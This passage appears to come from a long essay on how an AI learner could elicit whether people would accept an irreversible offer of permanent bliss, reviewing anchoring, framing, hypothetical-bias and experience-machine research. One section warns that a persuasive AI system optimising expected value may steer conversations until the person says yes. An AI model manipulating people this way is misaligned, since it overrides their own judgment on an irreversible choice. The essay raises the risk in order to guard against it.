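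Bidding in groups did not remove the anchor's effect either. When groups of six to eight people bid against one another in an auction, the bids within each group converged, but towards a level that depended on the group's anchor. People who read the same description of the offer and then discuss it could likewise agree on an answer that depends on the description.

Anchors affected rankings less than prices. More than 95% of the business students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, whatever their numbers. When people compared the noise with ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or running out of toothpaste, its rank didn't depend on the anchor. This is a reason to have people compare the offer with other lives instead of rating it from 0 to 10. But anchors can affect comparisons too. In a further experiment, they changed how people traded one experience for another.

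### Whether an experience is good or bad

A learner facing the offer has to determine whether the person would welcome permanent bliss at all, not what price they would put on it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) studied this more basic kind of judgement in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, using a poetry reading by Ariely.

Researchers asked half of a class of 146 students whether they would pay $2 to attend a poetry reading, and the other half whether they would attend if someone paid them $2. Then everyone learned that the reading was free. Of those who had considered paying, 35% wanted to come, against 8% of those who had considered being paid. In another class, students who had first thought about paying offered more money for a longer reading, while those who had first thought about being paid demanded more. Each group's answers were consistent, but the groups disagreed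 about whether the reading was something to pay for or something they should be paid to attend.

In the last experiment, 81 students first heard a minute of the poetry. Both questions were on the sheet, and each student answered one or the other depending on whether their social security number ended in an odd or an even digit. The students could see that the assignment was arbitrary and so gave no information about the quality of the reading. Even so, 49% of those who answered the paying question would have gone for free, compared with 9% of the others.

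These studies asked small groups mostly hypothetical questions, and the poetry experiments don't seem to have been directly replicated. Ariely and colleagues chose poetry because it was ambiguous, and they accept that some experiences are plainly good or bad. Bliss is plainly good as a feeling, but the offer combines it with other things, which makes it more like their example of a holiday with good meals and screaming children. They suspect that people find such mixtures harder to judge than a poetry reading.

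### How well the results have held up

Journals have retracted two other papers that Ariely co-wrote, the latest in September 2026, over signs that somebody had fabricated or tampered with data. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted after sleuths find signs of data tampering* quotes him saying he is not sure how it happened. Neither retraction involves the noise or poetry experiments. But the original data from the 132-person noise experiment are lost, so other teams' results matter more than usual.

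Those results are mixed. Fudenberg and colleagues repeated the shopping experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, using computer-generated numbers as anchors. The correlation between anchor and price (0 when the two are unrelated, 1 when they rise together perfectly) was between 0.32 and 0.52 in the original experiment. In the new experiments it ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 for selling prices and was close to zero for buying prices. They found no effect on prices for lotteries.

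*One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The 50-cent group asked for 29% more than the 10-cent group, about half the original gap, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2013) replied that the new experiment was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Nearly half of the Bologna prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to pull them down.

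*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) pooled three new experiments with earlier ones on consumer goods and found an average correlation of 0.27. Asking people first to recall what they had paid for similar things made no clear difference. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) pooled 53 studies and also found 0.27, and using real money didn't noticeably shrink the effect.

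The kind of number matters a good deal. The table gives the average correlations that Li and colleagues found, with a rough translation into yes-or-no answers. The translation assumes that people's leanings follow a bell curve, split evenly between yes and no, and that half of the people get a cue favouring yes while the rest get one favouring no. The share saying yes in the group cued towards yes is then $\Phi(r/\sqrt{1-r^2})$, where $r$ is the correlation and $\Phi(x)$ is the area under the bell curve up to $x$.

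| Where the number came from | Average correlation | Yes, unfavourable cue | Yes, favourable cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly random | 0.21 | 42% | 58% |
| Given without explanation | 0.28 | 39% | 61% |
| Related to the item | 0.42 | 32% | 68% |

*On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) reports a preregistered experiment in which 316 people rolled a ten-sided die to produce their own anchor and then priced a bottle of wine. The half with higher numbers asked for about 5% more, a difference well within chance. The paper's review of earlier work also found no effect when people could see that the number was meaningless.

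The two reviews disagree partly because they classify social security numbers differently. Li and colleagues count them as random. Ioannidis and colleagues call them questionable, since about a third of participants in one experiment thought their number was informative. They suggest that a number influences people mainly because they are too ready to believe it tells them something. If so, some of the evidence for constructed preferences is evidence of gullibility instead. The poetry experiment with odd and even digits is hard to explain that way, but it is one small experiment.

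Anchoring now looks moderate and uneven, and weaker than the first experiments suggested, but it is strongest in cases like the offer of permanent bliss. Among numbers that people could take as informative, Ioannidis and colleagues found a larger effect for unfamiliar goods than for familiar ones. Permanent bliss is unfamiliar to everyone, and almost any remark about it from an advanced AI system will sound informative. Nobody can experience it before deciding whether to accept, so the defence that experience settles people's preferences doesn't apply here, though it may well be right about keyboards.

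### Two true descriptions

Suppose a designer writes this description of the offer:

> You would feel as happy as a person can feel, every day for the rest of your life. The happiness would never fade, and it would not damage your health. You would never be lonely, bored or sad again. Would you like to accept?

A colleague writes another:

> You would undergo a change that nobody can reverse. You would probably stop seeing your friends and give up your work, and you would not miss them. You could never choose a different life. Do you consent?

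Both descriptions are accurate, but most people would probably find the first more attractive. The first leaves out the friends and the work, while the second leaves out the happiness. Both mention permanence, but the first presents it as a promise and the second as being unable to leave. The lines about never being lonely and not missing anyone describe much the same fact, though never being lonely sounds like a relief and not missing anyone sounds rather sinister. The closing questions also differ, since "accept" suggests a present and "consent" suggests an operation.

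Describing the same facts as losses instead of gains can greatly change people's choices. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described that programme as one under which 400 people would die, only 22% preferred it. The Many Labs project later repeated the experiment with 36 groups of participants and found the same effect, though smaller.

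It also matters whether people see the offer alone or beside an alternative. Ariely and colleagues describe a study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged one candidate at a time preferred the one with 1,000 jobs, presumably because they couldn't tell whether a given number of jobs was large. People who saw both preferred the one with 5,000. In the two-feature example, a pleasure score of 30 is as hard to judge alone as the number of jobs, whereas everyone understands losing their friends. A question about the offer alone may therefore make it look worse than a direct comparison with an ordinary life would.

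### A way of asking

No wording is neutral, since even a complete list of facts has to put one of them first. But a designer can still test whether the answer depends on the wording. To begin with, every version of the question should include the same facts: the happiness, its safety, its permanence, and the likely loss of friends and work. The person should be able to explain these facts back before answering. Otherwise, two versions may get different answers because people learned different things from them.

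The designer then writes four versions of the question. Two start with the gains and two with the losses. Within each pair, one version treats ordinary life as the default and asks whether the person would enter bliss. The other asks the person to imagine that they are already due to enter it, and whether they would stay out. Defaults can strongly affect choices. In a 2003 experiment on organ donation by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 42% agreed to be donors when they had to opt in and 82% when they had to opt out. Surveys about the experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies a lifetime of pleasant experiences, have reversed the default in a similar way. When the offer is real, the reversed default must stay imaginary. The person has to answer explicitly, and silence must never count as acceptance.

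Each question should be a choice between the offer and a described ordinary life, with no rating scale, no recommendation and no figures on how many others accepted. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* provides some support for this format. It reports four studies with 898 people, and anchoring disappeared in the two that used a visual scale or a choice between two answers. The format is not guaranteed to work, because the poetry effect appeared in yes-or-no answers.

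The person could also roll a die to decide which version comes first, so they can see that the order is not a hint. This may help, since the die had little effect on wine prices, though the poetry students were still influenced by something they could see was arbitrary. Warning people is probably not enough. *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2024) reports that warning people beforehand did not change how strongly anchors affected them.

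People should have months between versions to deliberate. The extra time may not remove the effect of the wording, and the studies with 898 people did not confirm that time affects anchoring. But those studies were about how quickly people answer, which is a poor guide to what months of reflection would do. A long gap also lets moods pass and lets people forget their earlier answers. If people go through the four versions a second time, the designer reverses the order.

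Four yes answers count as a yes, and four no answers count as a refusal. Any other combination means "no answer yet", and the person keeps their ordinary life.

Suppose people with no settled view say yes 61% of the time to the gain-first versions and 39% of the time to the loss-first ones. A single gain-first question would put 61 in 100 of them into permanent bliss. If their four answers were independent, only about 6 in 100 would say yes every time, and another 6 would say no every time. The remaining 88 or so would correctly be treated as having no answer yet, since they have no settled view. Some people who do have a settled wish would also have to wait. Someone who wants the offer and says yes 95% of the time to any version would pass on the first attempt about 81% of the time.

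The calculation fails if people repeat their first answer, as the noise experiments suggest they might. If everyone did, all those who first said yes would pass, which is half of these undecided people when the starting version is random. Agreement between one person's answers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The designer can check for this by comparing the first answers of people who started with different versions, since none of them had an earlier answer to repeat. If 61% say yes to one version and 39% to another, the wording has a large effect on the answers, however consistent each person is afterwards.

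Repeating the whole procedure would weaken it, just as asking a single question every year would. The learner should reopen the question only when the person asks, and the designer should limit how often that can happen.

The learner also needs to record which wording produced each answer, because a yes to the less attractive version is stronger evidence that the person wants the offer. Suppose the gain-first description gets a yes from 90% of people who want the offer and 70% of people who don't. If the two groups are the same size, a yes means a 56% chance that the person wants it. With pleasure capped at 10, that is below the 60% needed to break even. If the loss-first description gets a yes from 60% of those who want the offer and 10% of those who don't, a yes means an 86% chance, well above the threshold.

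If all preferences are constructed, four matching answers may reveal nothing deeper than one. People also construct their preferences about whom to marry and where to live, and others usually respect those preferences. But a person can leave a marriage or move back home, so it is reasonable to demand more stability from a preference about something nobody can leave.

### When the questioner is good at persuasion

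A fixed script can control the wording, but an AI system that talks freely with the person can invent new wordings as it goes, and current systems are very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared slow and direct persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points, about as much as the gap between the two descriptions in the example above.

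The covert arguments had little effect, which is somewhat reassuring. But people had at least heard of economic policy, and they may be easier to sway on a subject they have not yet formed an opinion on. A system that lives with someone for years could also raise the topic of bliss unprompted.

This can go wrong even if the system isn't malicious. If a learner assigns a value of 15 to the offer and 6 to an ordinary life, and searches for the conversation with the highest expected value, it will tend to find one that ends with the person saying yes.

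People should therefore write and finalize the script before the learner has any information about whom it will ask, and the system that reads it out should not be rewarded for either answer. The system can answer factual questions from a list checked by people with opposing views of the offer, but it should not argue, even if the person invites it to. If the person has already had a long conversation about bliss with a persuasive system, the designer should count that conversation as another wording of the question and wait some months before starting the four versions.

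## Correcting for the gap between saying and choosing

A careful script can limit the effect of wording, but saying yes to permanent bliss has no consequences while nobody can provide it. The same person might hesitate if it were available in the next room. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice is real. They have studied it for decades because they often need to value things that nobody buys or sells.

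The best-known example is the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in March 1989. By one estimate, the lost recreation in Prince William Sound was worth about $4 million. But many Americans who would never go there also cared about the damage, and no market price reflects that. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, describes a survey he and others carried out for the state of Alaska, which estimated that the American public would have paid about $3 billion to avoid such a spill.

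The method, also called contingent valuation, resembles a referendum. An interviewer describes a problem and a government plan to deal with it, states how much the plan would add to the person's taxes, and asks whether they would vote for it. The amount varies from person to person, and economists use the share who say yes at each amount to estimate how much people value the result. The Alaskan questionnaire was 39 pages long, plus 24 pages of maps, photographs and cards. Economists also use choice experiments, in which people pick between options described by their features, such as two train journeys with different prices and travel times. Asking people to choose between the offer and an ordinary life would be a choice experiment.

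### How large the gap is

To measure hypothetical bias, researchers present the same good in the same way to two groups, but only one group has to pay. They divide the average amount people in the other group said they would pay by the average amount people paid. A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio of 2 means the average stated amount was twice the average paid. When the same people both state an amount and make the real choice, the ratio tends to be smaller, perhaps because they want to look consistent.

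List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about 3. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, used stricter criteria, including only comparisons that measured hypothetical and actual values by the same method and in money. This left 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The mean ratio of hypothetical to actual value was 2.60, but the median was only 1.35. The ten largest ratios averaged 10.3, and the other 73 averaged 1.54.

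The bias is therefore usually modest but occasionally very large. Murphy and colleagues could not find what the extreme cases had in common, so nobody can tell in advance whether the bias for a new good will be extreme.

Later reviews mostly fall between these figures. Penn and Hu (2018) covered 131 studies in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, and Crane (2018) reports in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* that the average gap was almost twofold. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* also finds a factor of two, from 462 observations in 87 studies. Schmidt and Bijmolt pooled 77 studies in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* and found the lowest factor, about 1.2. The reviews draw on overlapping sets of experiments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Most of the "real" payments also come from experiments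 that only imitate a shop or a charity, and Hu suspects the true gap may be larger.

The evidence from choice experiments is more mixed. In their two-part review *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) found clear bias in slightly more than half of the studies that had looked for it. The bias was common in studies of shopping and transport, and often negligible in studies of health.

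Familiarity seems to explain some of this variation. Schläpfer and Fischhoff (2010), in *When are preferences consistent?*, propose that people's preferences are consistent only if the task is familiar or something can substitute for familiarity, such as a price in a competitive market or advice from a trusted, knowledgeable source. Their later paper, *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012), added these two factors to the models used in earlier reviews, which improved the models substantially. The offer meets neither condition, because nobody has faced such a choice, there is no market for it, and nobody knows enough about it to give good advice.

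### What the corrections do

The most common correction is a warning, which economists call cheap talk. Before the survey, the researcher explains that people tend to overstate what they would pay, suggests why, and asks the person to answer as if the choice were real. According to Crane, warnings reduced the gap by 41% in Penn and Hu's analysis. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that warnings work better when the initial bias is larger and when the researcher also reminds people of their budget.

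Warning people means telling them which way others go wrong. For example, "Many people say yes to bliss too readily" may be true, but nobody has evidence for it, and anyone who hears it will take it as advice to refuse.

Researchers can also ask people how certain they are of their answers and count an unsure yes as a no. In a 1997 study by Patricia Champ and colleagues, people promised to donate significantly more than others gave, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted only promises from people who were very certain. Crane reports that follow-up questions about certainty reduced the gap by 99%. Haghani and colleagues are more guarded in the second part of their review. They describe a study of flood protection in which adjusting for certainty raised the amounts people seemed willing to pay, and another which found that irrelevant information could shift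 people's certainty scores.

Counting unsure yeses as noes is a sensible precaution for the offer, but it doesn't show that the remaining yeses are accurate, because someone can be certain about a state they have never been in.

A newer method is to ask people to swear on their honour that they will answer truthfully, on the theory that a promise commits them. In one experiment, people under oath bid more sincerely in an imaginary auction than people with money at stake. Haghani and colleagues found only four tests of oaths in choice experiments, and in three of them the oath made no difference. Those three had no real choices for comparison, so there may have been no bias to remove. An oath can only prevent insincerity, and a person could sincerely swear that they would accept permanent bliss and then refuse it when offered.

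The remaining correction is to give people's answers consequences. Carson and his colleague Theodore Groves showed that, under certain conditions, answering honestly is a person's best strategy even if the answer has only some chance of influencing the outcome. The person has to care about the outcome and believe that they will have to pay if the plan goes ahead. Crane reports that stressing the consequences of people's answers reduced the gap by 95%. But Haghani and colleagues again found mixed results. In a survey about renewable energy, people who believed their answers would influence policy were willing to pay more, while those who believed they would have to pay were willing to pay less.

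In laboratory studies, researchers often give answers real consequences by drawing one of each person's choices at random and carrying it out. Suppose a designer did this with the offer, asked 10,000 people, and carried out one answer in every hundred. If 40% said yes, about 40 people would enter permanent bliss because of the survey. The designer could promise consequences without meaning it, but that would be a lie, and people might not believe it. A fully binding answer is an acceptance or a refusal, so the correction removes the bias by making the decision that the survey was meant to inform.

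Some researchers give people longer to think. Having a night to consider an imaginary vaccine reduced the amount people said they would pay, and later health studies found reductions of up to about 40%. In one study in Africa, researchers asked how much money people would need to take part in programmes to improve public hygiene, then compared the answers with what people did. People with time to think named lower amounts than those who answered at once, and both groups named less than it took in practice, so the extra time made the answers less accurate. If a designer leaves months between questions about bliss, the delay may not bring people's answers closer to what they would do.

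### One calibration, worked through

Instead of changing the survey, an economist can correct the answers afterwards. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to their data that predicts the amount people pay, $A$, from the amount they say they would pay, $H$, both in dollars:

$$\ln A = 0.199 + 0.498\,\ln H + 0.046\,(\ln H)^2$$

The average stated amount in their data was $26.55, and its logarithm is 3.279. The three terms on the right are 0.199, 1.633 and 0.495, which add up to 2.327. Undoing the logarithm gives a predicted payment of $10.24, so people said about 2.6 times what they would pay. For the median stated amount of $7.18, the predicted payment is $3.89 and the ratio falls to about 1.8, so dividing every answer by the same number would be a mistake.

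The curve fits well, accounting for about 83% of the variation in payments. But the stated amounts ran only from 8 cents to $301. Above about $36,000, the formula predicts that people would pay more than they say they would. Someone who said they would pay $1 million, for example, would really pay about $7.7 million. Murphy and colleagues make no such prediction, and nothing in their data supports it. It depends entirely on the shape of the curve beyond the last observation, just as the value of the offer in the two-feature example depended on whether pleasure had a cap.

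### Why the correction doesn't carry over

Calibration requires some real choices of the same good, or of goods that resemble it. The simplest case is a yes-or-no question. Let $s$ be the share of people who say yes, $y$ the share of those people who would accept in reality, and $n$ the share of the people who say no but would accept in reality. Then

$$\text{share who would accept} = s\,y + (1-s)\,n$$

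Suppose 40% of people surveyed by a shop say they will buy a new kind of bicycle. The shop later checks and finds that 70% of those who said yes bought one, as did 10% of those who said no. The share who bought is $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.1$, or 34%. The next time the shop runs such a survey, it can use the 70% and the 10% to forecast how many people will buy.

If 40% of people say yes to the offer, a designer can't follow up to see who accepts. Both $y$ and $n$ could be anything from 0 to 1, so the share who would accept could be anything from 0 to 100%. It doesn't help much to assume that people who say yes are at least as likely to accept as people who say no, because everyone in both groups might accept, or everyone might refuse. The designer could use the values of $y$ and $n$ from bicycle purchases, but that would assume people treat an irreversible change to their whole lives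 like a purchase.

More sophisticated methods have the same requirement. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses people's stated answers to sort them into types, not to predict their choices. Someone who gives a 90% chance of taking a job whatever it pays is a different type from someone who says 90% at high pay and 10% at low pay, even if both exaggerate. The method then takes what people of each type did when they really faced a given situation and averages it over all the types.

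They tried this on American survey data about retirement. In 2016, people under 65 estimated their chances of working in two years if their health were good and if it were poor. A second survey in 2018 recorded their health and whether they were working. The stated answers implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Actual choices and the combined method both implied a smaller effect. The method made impressive use of biased answers, but it worked because some people did fall ill and the researchers could see what they did. No type of person has ever had the chance to accept permanent bliss, so the method would have no choices to average.

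### Which way people would be wrong

If a designer knew that people say yes to the offer too readily, even a crude correction could help. The reviews seem to support such a correction because they mostly find overstatement, but they mostly cover how much money people would pay for something. Accepting the offer means giving up one's present life in exchange for bliss. The closest measurements are of how much money people would accept to give something up, and there are few of them. List and Gallet had only eight, two of which came from a single study and had ratios at least 17 times the average of the others. Murphy and colleagues left this kind of question out of their analysis because there was so little data.

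Even with payments, people sometimes understate what they would pay. Carson and colleagues gathered 616 comparisons between survey answers and values inferred from behaviour, such as how far people travel to go fishing. On average the survey values were 11% lower. Carson acknowledges that published studies of this kind tend to report either close agreement or a very large gap, which suggests that some results depend on what the researchers expected. He also observes that surveys overpredict sales of new products and underpredict sales of existing ones. He thinks people answer strategically in both cases. They say yes to a new product so that a company will sell it, and they can decide later whether to buy. With an existing product, they pretend to be less interested in the hope of a lower price.

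The offer would be a new product in this sense. Someone slightly interested in bliss might say yes in a survey so that somebody develops it, while intending to reconsider later. Another person might be tempted by the offer but say no because they fear that their husband would accept it.

Self-image could also push people's answers in either direction. Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter compared imaginary and real choices about a wildlife campaign and about a voucher. People overstated their willingness to pay for the campaign but not for the voucher, apparently because saying they support wildlife makes them look good even if they don't pay. With bliss, refusing may look good. People can easily say they would never give up their children for a pleasant feeling, but they would find it much harder to refuse after a bad year if the bliss were actually available. On the other hand, people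 may say yes more readily when the choice is imaginary, because they don't actually have to give up their children.

These possibilities don't cancel out, and nobody knows which is strongest. Suppose 40% say yes and a designer halves the figure because people usually overstate by a factor of two. The correction is exactly right if 20% would really accept, but if 60% would, it doubles the error from 20 percentage points to 40. People can also mispredict how bliss would feel, which can affect real choices as well as imaginary ones.

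### Whether such answers are usable at all

Economists have argued for more than thirty years about whether to use survey answers of this kind even for oil spills. After the Exxon Valdez settlement, Exxon held a conference to present research it had sponsored, and the overall conclusion was that contingent valuation was unreliable. The US government then asked a panel of experts, chaired by the Nobel laureates in economics Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, to examine the method for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) was cautiously favourable. As Carson quotes it, a well-conducted study could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process".

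The panel also recommended testing whether people would pay more for a clearly larger benefit, by asking one group about a small benefit and another group about the larger one. A notorious survey seemed to fail this test, because people would pay about the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil. Carson points out that the questionnaire also gave these numbers as shares of the bird population: much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2%. Treating them alike was therefore fairly reasonable. When another researcher repeated the survey with 1% and 10% of the population, people offered considerably more for the larger share. Carson found 30 other studies that had passed such a test.

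Jerry Hausman, who had edited the volume of papers from the Exxon conference, was not persuaded. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, Hausman (2012) argues that three problems have persisted through two decades of research. People overstate what they would pay, they demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and their answers change too little with the amount of a good on offer. He thinks many respondents have no stable preferences and are "inventing their answers on the fly". He concludes that contingent valuation studies should have "zero weight" in public decisions until researchers solve these problems.

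Carson replies that markets show many of the same oddities, and that most of the evidence for overstatement comes from surveys that told people their answers would have no effect. He also points to surveys that closely matched the wording of a real ballot and predicted the vote well. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013) argues more modestly that the debate is still open and that dismissing the method is unwarranted. Economists have continued to use it. In 2017 Robert Johnston and colleagues published guidelines, *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, and Haghani and colleagues recommend that every choice experiment include at least one correction for hypothetical bias.

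Carson seems to have the better case where surveys concern policies that people can understand, whose consequences they believe in, and where their answers can be compared with some real behaviour. His best evidence comes from studies in which such comparisons were possible. No such comparison is possible for the offer, and Hausman's suspicion that people invent their answers is most plausible for a state nobody has ever been in.

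Carson also argues that a government that ignores surveys will value unspoiled coastline at zero, which is never likely to be right. Hausman would rather leave such decisions to experts and elected politicians. Neither position fits the offer well, because a learner that asks each person separately doesn't need an average value for the whole population, and no expert has experienced permanent bliss.

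Such a learner can use the person's answers without calibrating them, as long as it stops if they refuse and responds to an early yes only by asking again. If the person rates their certainty at 10 out of 10, the learner should record the 10 and not convert it into a 95% chance that they would accept, because no study has shown how often people who give that rating actually accept.

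## Reading the surveys on offers of this kind

Nobody seems to have surveyed people about the offer itself, but philosophers and psychologists have asked about several things like it. The best known is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. Brain scientists float a person in a tank, attach electrodes to their brain and give them any experience they want, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While inside, the person believes it is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so the person doesn't have to stay outside to look after them. In Nozick's first version the person comes out every two years, and in his 1989 version they stay in for life.

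Nozick expected most people to refuse the offer, and thought this showed that they care about more than how their lives feel. Many philosophers took the refusals to refute hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. Hedonism is a claim about what benefits people, but their answers are also evidence about what they would choose and approve of.

The machine differs from the offer in three ways. It gives people false beliefs, whereas someone in permanent bliss could know exactly what had happened to them. It involves a tank and electrodes, which many people would find unpleasant to think about. It also replaces everyone they know with convincing imitations, whereas the offer would probably end those relationships without supplying imitations. The false beliefs and the tank should make people like the machine less than the offer, while the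 imitations should make them like it more.

### Who refuses the machine

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven versions of the experience machine story. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 66 (84%) preferred reality. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter description of the machine, and 71% refused the offer.

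Some of these people were refusing something other than the machine Nozick described. According to *The Experience Machine*, a research review in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of the refusers in Weijers's study rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Excluding them leaves about 44 refusals and 13 acceptances, a 77% refusal rate, so disbelief doesn't explain why most people refused.

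Other students said they had responsibilities to others, and 9% of those who refused thought coming out every two years would be depressing. Weijers also discounted answers that called the machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia calls this unfair, because artificiality was one of Nozick's reasons for refusing.

### People who are already inside

In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers (2013) explains the refusals mainly by status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are, and gives two examples from other research. In one study, researchers rewarded students with either a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random, and only about 10% swapped, although swapping was free. In the other, some electricity customers had a reliable, expensive supply and some had a cheaper, less reliable one. Both groups saw the same six combinations of price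 and reliability. About 60% of each group preferred the one labelled as their own, and only 6% preferred the other group's.

One way to look for this bias is to reverse the story, as in the reversal test. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked undergraduates to imagine being told that they had been in a machine all along because of a mistake. In the wording quoted by *a response to experience machine* (2022), they could return to real life, or stay connected and have the conversation erased from their memory.

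The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that when De Brigard told students nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to go back to them. When he told them they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did. When he told them they were in a maximum-security prison, only 13% did.

De Brigard concludes that people value the life they have, even if it is virtual. The encyclopedia's review compares the 84% who preferred reality in Nozick's version with the 13% in the prison version. This exaggerates the effect, because anyone who likes comfort has a reason to avoid prison. The 54% is a fairer comparison, but De Brigard never tried Nozick's original on the same students. Each of his groups had only 24 people, so the true figure behind the 54% could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

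Neither the status quo nor reality can be all that mattered to these students. The status quo was the same in all three versions, yet the prison still made people less willing to leave the machine, and if only reality had mattered, everyone would have left.

Weijers tried to remove the status quo instead of reversing it. In his version, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He now has to choose one permanently. About 55% of students said he should choose the machine.

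That is about 40 percentage points above the figure for Nozick's story. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 points of the rise to rewriting the story to remove distractions, 12 to asking about a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to removing the status quo. In an earlier round of the experiment, removing the status quo had a similar effect, raising support for the machine from 48% to 60%. Status quo bias therefore seems to be real, but it explains less than a third of the difference between the two stories.

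Boris also has an advantage over anyone considering the offer because he has already lived both ways. Students who recommended the machine may have been relying on his good experiences in it as much as ignoring the status quo.

The 12-point difference from asking about a stranger matters when deciding whom to ask. If people find the machine more suitable for somebody else than for themselves, a doctor or other mentor may be more willing to accept the offer for a patient than the patient would be.

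### The people left behind

The philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's samples were too small, his description of the procedure was too brief, and his participants were all students. Smith also pointed out that the reversed story does not exactly mirror Nozick's, because someone who leaves the machine loses every friend and relative they have ever known. Staying may therefore show attachment to those people rather than to the status quo.

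Smith's own survey covered a much more varied group in two countries. In one version, people who returned to reality would have to start their lives again, and 71% chose to stay in the machine. De Brigard had found that 59% chose to stay when given similar wording. Majorities in both surveys chose to stay, which suggests that using students was not a serious problem, but this leaves the question about relationships open.

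Weijers had illustrated the same difficulty with a story. A philosopher discovers that he has been living in a machine and visits reality, where he meets his father. After a few conversations, he realises that this man is not the person he knows as Dad. Weijers accepts that it could be rational to return to the machine for the sake of one's relationships there. He adds that this would help hedonists, because people could then reasonably prefer the life they experience to the real one.

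In 2018 Weijers tested the effect of relationships directly, with American participants recruited online. He asked 140 of them whether accepting a permanent place in a machine would be the best thing for themselves, leaving aside the effect on others. The machine would provide enhanced versions of their favourite people. Of this group, 42% said they should accept. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, so they would never have contact with the real people again. Of these, 68% said they should accept.

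The 26-point rise is more than twice the effect of removing the status quo for Boris, but relationships may not explain all of it. When everyone a person loves has left, the status quo is gone too. The person may also take the fact that so many people accepted as a sign that the machine is good.

Whatever the reason, this result creates a problem for a learner that asks each person separately. Each person who accepts permanent bliss disappears from other people's lives, which may make refusing less attractive to those who remain. The number who accept could therefore depend on whom the learner asks first, and nobody who has accepted could come back if the others changed their minds. A designer could reduce the problem by asking each person about two cases, one in which their family stays and one in which it has gone, and counting only a yes to both as acceptance.

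Weijers also compared those who accepted with those who refused. In the group whose families had stayed, people who were interested in virtual reality, or who had felt depressed during the past week, were more likely to accept. He tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, so some of these links may be due to chance. The link with depression is plausible, though, and it supports spacing the questions far apart.

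### Pleasure without a false world

Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with an experience pill, which makes life feel much better without changing how the person perceives the world. The share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. They also tested a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. This pill is even less disruptive, but it is further from an offer of bliss.

According to the encyclopedia, researchers shouldn't compare the pill with the machine, because the pill offers a choice between pleasure and feelings that suit the situation, rather than between pleasure and reality. Somebody on the pill might feel wonderful at a funeral, for example. That is a fair criticism if the aim is to find out whether people value reality. But this difference makes the pill more relevant to the offer, which also needs no false world.

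The pill question still omits much of what a person would lose by accepting the offer. In the two-feature example, the pill would move someone from $(6, 6)$ to perhaps $(10, 6)$, with more pleasure and no less engagement. The function $e$ rates the two lives equally, while $p$ and the average both favour the pill. Yet 47% refused it, perhaps because they distrusted drugs or cared about having feelings that fit their circumstances. A learner with only those two features could not represent that concern.

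*The Universal pure pleasure machine* (Inglis, 2021) describes a scenario that is closer to the offer in another way. The imaginary machine produces a constant high like that of heroin, with no virtual world, and every being that can feel is plugged into one. Inglis asked people at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should desire to achieve, and only 5.3% said yes.

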